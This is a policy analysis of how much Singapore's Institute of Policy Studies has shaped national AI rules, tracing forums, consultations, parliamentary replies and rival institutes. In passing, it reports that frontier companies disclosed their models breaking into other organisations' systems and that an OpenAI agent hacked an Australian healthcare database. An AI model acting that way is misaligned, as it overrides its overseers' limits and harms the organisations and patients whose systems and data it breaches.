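The clearest remarks about AI and the law came at the SGLaw200 Youth Forum on 13 May 2026, which IPS and the Ministry of Law held to mark 200 years of Singapore's modern legal system. About 500 people attended the invitation-only forum, according to *Future justice through young eyes*, an account by the host, Singapore Management University.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong gave the opening address. In *PM Lawrence Wong at SGLaw200 Youth Forum*, Wong (2026) asked who should be accountable when an AI system makes a wrong medical diagnosis or a self-driving car kills someone. It could be the developer, whoever wrote the algorithms, the company that deployed the system or the user. He said that Singapore would have to rethink basic assumptions about responsibility and liability, and that people, not algorithms, must ultimately decide questions of justice.

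PDPC left legal liability out of the Model Framework in 2020, so the prime minister was acknowledging a gap that had lasted six years. He did not say how or when the government would close it, and he warned that moving too fast could stifle innovation. He also said that rights exist only on paper if people do not know how to use them. He was talking about access to justice in general, but the point also applies to a job applicant rejected by software.

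One of the forum's five breakout tracks was on AI and digital assets, and IPS published a recording of it (Institute of Policy Studies, *SGLaw200 Youth Forum*). The May newsletter lists AI governance among the subjects participants discussed, but gives no conclusions or recommendations (Institute of Policy Studies, 2026). The joint press release, *SGLaw200 Youth Forum underscores role of youth* (Ministry of Law and Institute of Policy Studies, 2026), names the chief executive of DBS and a government affairs director from Microsoft among the panellists. Both companies had adopted the Model Framework.

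A forum two months later was closer to lawmaking, though it was about social media. MDDI and IPS held it on 17 July 2026 to discuss child-safe digital environments, as part of consultations that the ministry hoped would help shape legislation, according to Singapore Law Watch. In *Closing Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the MDDI-IPS Forum*, Teo (2026) said she had heard strong support for access that depends on a child's age and for making platforms responsible for their design. She said that if a platform would not or could not become safe enough for children, it would be better to block under-18s from using it.

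The forum has some bearing on AI because Teo has said that age checks may later extend to AI chatbots, as Singapore Law Watch also reported. It also shows that IPS can help bring officials and the public together to discuss a specific legal proposal. But the account of what people supported comes from the minister who made the proposal, and she did not say in her speech how many participants disagreed, or why.

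AI was a smaller topic at several other events. In October 2025, IPS and OnePeople.sg, an organisation that promotes racial harmony, hosted a conference for about 200 community, religious and grassroots leaders (Institute of Policy Studies, 2025). The panel discussed the rise of AI along with migration, demographic change and openness to sensitive conversations. A minister there called for "guardrails" against identity politics. The same IPS newsletter describes a conference with the Singapore Business Federation at which speakers wanted more companies to adopt AI.

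In November 2025, Piyush Gupta, a former chief executive of DBS, spoke about AI in finance in the IPS-Nathan Lectures. He said AI can tailor financial services to each customer, but warned about scams, cyber risks and problems in governing data and AI.

The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, rather than IPS, ran a 2024 panel that included Carol Soon, who was still at the institute. The other speakers included Janil Puthucheary, then a senior minister of state at MDDI, and Sandy Kunvatanagarn of OpenAI. The school's account of the discussion (Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, 2024) quotes Puthucheary as saying that policymakers already used AI for research and for synthesising and correcting material. He added that policymaking still needs a "humanistic touch" at some point. His remarks concerned the government's own use of AI, which the frameworks for companies do not address.

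### Closed-door discussions

Many organisations run closed-door discussions under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

IPS held four closed-door discussions with representatives of small and medium-sized firms between 3 and 11 February 2026. According to its May newsletter, they were meant to provide feedback and recommendations to a government taskforce on economic resilience and to the committees reviewing Singapore's economic strategy. IPS then published a report by Faizal bin Yahya, Gillian Koh and three colleagues, which the public can compare with what the government later does. The discussions were about innovation and business development, but IPS could use the same format to consult small firms about AI rules, as Soon and Tan recommended in 2023.

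Privacy would help in such a consultation. A company that uses software to screen job applicants might admit in a private meeting with other employers that its recruiters almost never overrule the software, but it has little reason to say so at a public conference. An official could mention a legal duty that the ministry is considering without newspapers reporting it as settled policy. A critic who depends on government grants or data might also be blunter in private.

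Closed-door dialogues mainly disadvantage the people who are not in the room. If they read in a summary that participants preferred voluntary guidance, they may not be able to tell whether most participants held this view or only two large companies did, or whether an official encouraged it. They also cannot correct a false claim that they never heard. The rejected applicant has no say unless IPS invites someone to speak for applicants, and nobody can check whether it did without a guest list.

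IPS has tried a more open format for another sensitive subject. It brought together 24 citizens, permanent residents and foreigners for four structured sessions on how locals and foreigners get along, then published its own report and one by the participants. IPS staff later wrote that the participants had continued to respect one another despite tensions over jobs and identity. The format might work less well with companies and regulators, whose representatives, unlike ordinary residents, have an employer's position to protect.

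The institute's newsletters from late 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 do not mention a closed-door discussion on AI rules. IPS may have held some without announcing them, so officials and critics may still have discussed the subject in private. Two other Singapore institutes have held a closed-door roundtable on AI governance, and the published account of it is Tech for Good Institute's *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia*.

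## How much influence IPS has had

There is little public evidence that IPS has changed Singapore's AI rules. Since 2023 the government has moved part of the way towards several of Soon and Tan's proposals, but other people wanted the same changes, and the latest shift followed a cyberattack in Australia. IPS has good access to ministers, and its director has held government posts while running it. Those ties may make officials more likely to listen to its researchers, but may also make the researchers more careful about what they say.

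### What would count as evidence

The most convincing evidence of influence would be a minister or a government paper citing IPS research as a reason for a decision. Weaker evidence would be an agency commissioning IPS to study a question it was about to decide, or IPS researchers sitting on the body that advised the agency.

A policy that resembles an earlier IPS proposal is weak evidence that IPS influenced it. Soon and Tan took most of their ideas from the EU, Britain and the United States, so a ministry that introduced risk tiers next year could have taken them directly from the EU's AI Act. A policy that included a detail only IPS had suggested would be stronger evidence, but the 2023 paper has few such details.

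On at least one other subject, IPS comes closer to meeting the stronger tests. In February 2026 He Ting Ru, an opposition member of parliament, asked Josephine Teo about IPS findings on how the government talks about the contributions of citizens and foreigners. According to the Workers' Party's *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions* (2026), Teo replied that the government had initiated the study "in partnership with" IPS, and she agreed with its finding that Singaporeans' contributions deserve recognition. But she mostly listed existing campaigns and announced no new policy.

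There is less evidence of IPS's influence on AI policy. MDDI answered at least five parliamentary questions about AI rules between October 2025 and September 2026 without mentioning IPS. The replies cite no outside research, so the omission does not rule out influence.

IPS also has no obvious seat on the main advisory bodies. According to Asia Society, the advisory council on AI ethics that the government set up in 2018 consisted of government and private-sector representatives. The prime minister chairs the National AI Council, which dates from February 2026 and sets the direction of AI policy, according to MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026). Tech for Good Institute describes this council as inter-ministerial.

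IPS researchers sit on other boards. Mathew Mathews, for example, is on the MoneySense Council, which covers financial education. Chew Han Ei "collaborates closely with public agencies" to inform policy, according to his biography in the January 2026 conference programme (Institute of Policy Studies), but it names no agency or policy. IPS researchers also take commissions, and they led a report on hunger for The Food Bank Singapore, as IPS (2026) announced in its May newsletter. A similar commission from IMDA on AI rules would be good evidence of influence, but there is no public sign of one.

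The clearest citation of the institute's AI work comes from another think tank, the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) at Nanyang Technological University. *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore* (Cayabyab and Trajano, 2026) cites the IPS literacy framework when it observes that Singapore combines high AI use with persistent social inequality. It does not cite the framework as a basis for rules.

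IPS may have some influence in private. In its April newsletter, IPS (2026) describes a lunch on the 2026 budget for its Corporate Associates, with the minister Indranee Rajah and a senior parliamentary secretary. The discussion included AI regulation and responsible adoption, but IPS does not report what anyone proposed or whether the minister agreed.

### What happened to the 2023 proposals

| Proposal | Government action since | Others who favoured it | Documented link to IPS |
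|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for high-risk AI | No general AI law; guidelines for financial firms; stronger safeguards under study | The EU, Harjani, several members of parliament | None |
| Labels on chatbots and AI content | Ban on manipulated election content; voluntary guidelines for chatbots | The EU, China, members of parliament | None for labels; IPS published a paper on AI and elections in the year of the ban |
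| A right to challenge AI decisions | A law on online harms, but no general right | Britain, Australia, the United States | None |
| Consulting small firms | A programme to help 10,000 enterprises use AI | Participants in a Tech for Good Institute roundtable, on helping small firms | IPS consulted small firms for a government taskforce, but on innovation |
| AI literacy | More teaching in schools and universities | RSIS | RSIS cites the later IPS framework; no link to a government decision |

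If IMDA noticed the first proposal, it responded coolly. Four months after the paper came out, IMDA's Lee Wan Sie gave a presentation to an international standards committee. Her slides (JTC 1, 2023) call it "premature to impose hard regulations" and say the focus for now should be on helping industry adopt AI guidance voluntarily. In 2024 Teo said there were no immediate plans for an overarching AI law, as Yeong reported.

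By July 2026 the ministry had set out when it might regulate. It would consider how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It added that it would act in time where existing measures were inadequate and it could design a suitable response. These criteria would allow a law on high-risk AI, but they are too general to commit the government to one. Alex Yeo, the member whose question prompted this reply, also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of automated decisions such as hiring, but it did not answer yes or no.

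Teo went further on 17 September, writing on LinkedIn that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, which relies on thousands of standards and regulations (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Five days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had called for AI companies to slow down. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all recently disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems. The Singapore safeguards Teo mentioned were AI Verify, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Model Framework, all of which come from the government or national bodies.

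Then an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian healthcare database, and members of parliament asked whether Singapore's systems could withstand something similar. Teo replied on 6 October that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, CNA reported. This is the closest the government has come to the main IPS proposal, but the hack explains the timing far better than a working paper from three years earlier. The paper may have made the idea more familiar to officials, though nothing in the public record confirms this.

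The shift may also be smaller than it sounds. The day after Teo's reply, Tan Kiat How told parliament that the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen" its frameworks for AI agents (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). MDDI had used almost the same sentence in a reply in October 2025. Between the two statements, the review did produce IMDA's framework for agents, but that framework is voluntary.

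The financial sector has gone further. On 7 October the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, which take effect a year later. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms are expected to make clear who is accountable, manage risks throughout an AI system's life and cover AI from third parties. The guidelines are not law, but banks have good reason to meet their supervisor's expectations. They resemble the duty to assess risks that Soon and Tan wanted for companies that deploy AI. But the central bank already had its own AI principles, FEAT, so it had little need for IPS to raise the subject.

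The newest work is on how to identify AI agents and check their authority, which the 2023 proposals did not cover. In November, the member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. Jasmin Lau replied that people need to know who an agent is, what it may do and who answers for it, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?' Singapore working on safeguards as adoption grows* (2026). The central bank is developing checks on an agent's authority before a transaction goes through. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal registry to help public agencies track the agents they deploy and the officers responsible for them. Lau said a national registry might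 eventually be necessary.

#### Labels and election content

Judged by timing alone, the 2024 election law is the most likely example of IPS influence, because Soon and Quek published their paper on AI and elections that year. According to MDDI, parliament passed the law to prevent the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content about candidates. It bans some content rather than requiring labels, so it does not follow the 2023 proposal. The title of Soon and Quek's September article, *Go beyond laws to keep AI from tainting elections*, also suggests they were responding to a legal approach the government already favoured.

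The government has not made labels compulsory elsewhere. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, the member of parliament Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools. MDDI (2026) replied that technical solutions were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured. IMDA has since issued guidelines, also voluntary, on what companies should tell users about a generative AI chatbot's capabilities, limitations and safeguards. When another member asked in September about making some disclosures mandatory, MDDI (2026) referred to the criteria it had given in July.

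IMDA's framework for agents comes closer to what Soon and Tan wanted. As MDDI pointed out in May, the framework advises organisations to tell users upfront that they are dealing with an agent. The government has so far accepted the practice but not required it.

#### Redress, small firms and literacy

The relevant law on redress is the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which was still a bill in October 2025 and which MDDI called "upcoming" the following February. The ministry lists it among the protections against online harms. It could help someone humiliated by a deepfake, but not a job applicant rejected by software, whose complaint would be about an employer's decision rather than harmful material online. The applicant would have to rely on the Workplace Fairness Act, which deals with discrimination. Someone the software ranked badly for another faulty reason would still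 have no general right to challenge the result.

Chew is a possible link between IPS and the online safety law, because he researches online harms and sits on the board of SG Her Empowerment, a non-profit. But neither fact shows that he or IPS affected the law.

Small firms mainly get help with using AI. Petir's *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), an article from the ruling party's magazine, describes a new programme to help 10,000 enterprises become fluent in AI. Soon and Tan had asked instead for consultation on the rules. IPS's consultations with small firms in February fed into economic policy. They are the best-documented link between IPS and the government on any of the five subjects, but they were not about AI rules.

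Singapore has made more progress on AI literacy. Cayabyab and Trajano report that the education ministry has begun to include it more systematically in the curriculum. Nanyang Technological University requires first-year students to take a course that covers AI literacy and ethical evaluation, and the National University of Singapore requires computing students to study digital and AI ethics. Schools and universities had plenty of reasons to do this once students were using chatbots for homework. Cayabyab and Trajano also propose a national framework of their own, with standards for ethical reasoning about AI. If the government introduces a common framework, both think tanks could plausibly say they had suggested it.

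### Institutions closer to the drafting

Other bodies in Singapore work more directly on AI rules than IPS does:

| Institution | Status and known funding | Main work on AI governance | Contact with officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | University institute with outside sponsors | Papers on regulation, elections and literacy; surveys | Ministers at its events; director's government posts |
| IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Institute | Government agency; national testing body | Frameworks, testing tools and model evaluations | IMDA officials write the guidance |
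| Singapore Management University | University; state research funding from 2018 | Legal research | Roundtable with IMDA and MDDI |
| NUS AI Institute | University; governance team came from AI Singapore, a national programme | Roundtables and research on responsible AI | IMDA officials on its panels |
| RSIS | Graduate school within a university | Surveys on support for AI and its regulation | Took part in the roundtable with IMDA and MDDI |
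| Tech for Good Institute | Non-profit | Yearly report on technology governance in six countries | Closed-door roundtable with IMDA and MDDI |
| Singapore Institute of International Affairs (SIIA) | Independent non-profit | Policy dialogues, mainly about Southeast Asia | Dialogue with Teo |

The Safety Institute is best placed to tell the drafters about technical problems because some of its people also work on policy. An event page for Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore* says Vanessa Wilfred leads IMDA's work on AI governance policy and was part of the Safety Institute's founding team. If a safeguard fails the institute's tests, she can learn of it directly rather than at a conference.

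The NUS AI Institute also works on AI governance in more detail than IPS does. In October 2023 its governance team held a roundtable on how to divide responsibility between the developer of an AI system and the company that deploys it, according to its *AI Governance Roundtables*. That was two and a half years before the prime minister raised the question at the IPS law forum. Later meetings covered explainability, misinformation and how governance could help ordinary companies adopt AI.

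In May 2025, eight months before IMDA issued its framework for agents, the team held a symposium on how to govern them. Lee Wan Sie of IMDA said there that general-purpose tools were no longer enough and that agents needed human oversight suited to the context, as well as monitoring after deployment (NUS AI Institute's *AISG AI Research Symposium 2025* (2025)). The later framework covers both. She may have been describing what IMDA already planned, so the overlap does not prove that the academics influenced the framework. But they did discuss the subject with an official from the agency that issued it before it came out, and the record does not show IPS doing the same.

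Singapore Management University, which received the 2018 research grant, has a Centre for Digital Law, where Allen and colleagues work. In March 2026 the centre co-hosted the closed-door roundtable with the Tech for Good Institute. The institute names the participants, who included Lee Wan Sie and an MDDI official, as well as people from RSIS, AI Singapore, OpenAI, Amazon and TikTok, but nobody from IPS. Absence from one meeting does not mean much, as IPS staff may have had other plans or not been invited. But the roundtable shows that officials can seriously discuss AI rules with outsiders without IPS.

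RSIS has better public-opinion data on regulation than IPS. Cayabyab and Trajano use the school's online survey of 1,014 adults from May 2024. Older respondents knew less about AI but supported regulating it more. Respondents who scored higher on questions about their ethical attitudes were also more likely to support both AI research and AI regulation. Cayabyab and Trajano suggest that ethical awareness encourages people to engage with AI, but a single survey cannot establish this. People who describe themselves as highly ethical may also tend to give answers that sound responsible. The survey was also two years old when the report appeared, which is a long time for opinions about AI. An official could still learn more about support for rules from it than from the published IPS findings on chatbots and friendship.

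Ministers also speak at other institutes' events. SIIA hosted Teo for a discussion of AI two days after Singapore Perspectives 2026 (SIIA's *Singapore Institute of International Affairs Year Opener 2026* (2026)). The defence minister gave a lecture for the 30th anniversary of RSIS in September (CNA's *RSIS can help reduce risk of miscalculation amid geopolitical tensions* (2026)). IPS may get senior ministers more often. For example, the prime minister spoke at one of its conferences in July 2025 (Petir's *3 key-takeaways from PM Lawrence Wong's dialogue at the IPS-SBF Conference* (2025)).

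### Government ties and independence

Janadas Devan was the government's chief of communications from 2012 until March 2023. The conference programme from January 2026 lists him as director of IPS, deputy secretary in the Prime Minister's Office and senior adviser on government communications in MDDI. An undated speaker page from Les Rencontres Économiques, an economics conference, still lists him as an adviser to both MDDI and the Prime Minister's Office, but not as deputy secretary. He may have left that post, or the organisers may have shortened his biography. He probably still advises the government, but the latest dated confirmation is from January 2026.

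The head of a think tank that comments on AI policy has therefore also worked for the ministry in charge of it. This may help IPS, because Devan knows the officials and how they make decisions, and a minister is more likely to read criticism from someone they know. The public may not mind such ties much. In RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), respondents trusted the national government and local academics to oversee AI, but had little confidence in international organisations.

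The less favourable reading is that IPS researchers may avoid saying things that would embarrass their director's other employer, even if nobody orders them to. They could choose a safer subject, such as literacy, or change "must" to "could" without outsiders knowing.

Working Paper No. 52 is evidence against the stronger versions of this worry. In it, Soon and Tan called for the government to consider binding law. When the paper came out in August 2023, IMDA thought such law premature, and Devan was apparently already advising the ministry above IMDA. Devan evidently did not stop its publication. The study that He Ting Ru raised in parliament is a milder counterexample. It gave an opposition politician material for questioning the government's communications, the subject on which Devan advises.

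Neither case shows that IPS researchers feel free to say anything. Soon and Tan wrote cautiously, and a proposal that the government "might" legislate is easier to publish than a finding that a named ministry had failed to protect people. IPS has also not updated Soon and Tan's case for binding rules. That could be caution, but Soon's departure is a simpler explanation, especially as ministers now talk about stronger safeguards, which should make the subject less awkward than it was in 2023.

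Money could also affect what IPS publishes. The conference programme lists outside supporters, including Zuellig Initiatives Philanthropiques, but not how much each gave. Companies that attend IPS lunches with ministers may prefer voluntary guidance, which would give IPS a reason to be tactful towards business as well as the government. The other institutes have similar ties. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Deloitte each hosted one of the NUS roundtables, and SIIA held its discussion with Teo at UBS, a bank with an executive on the SIIA council.
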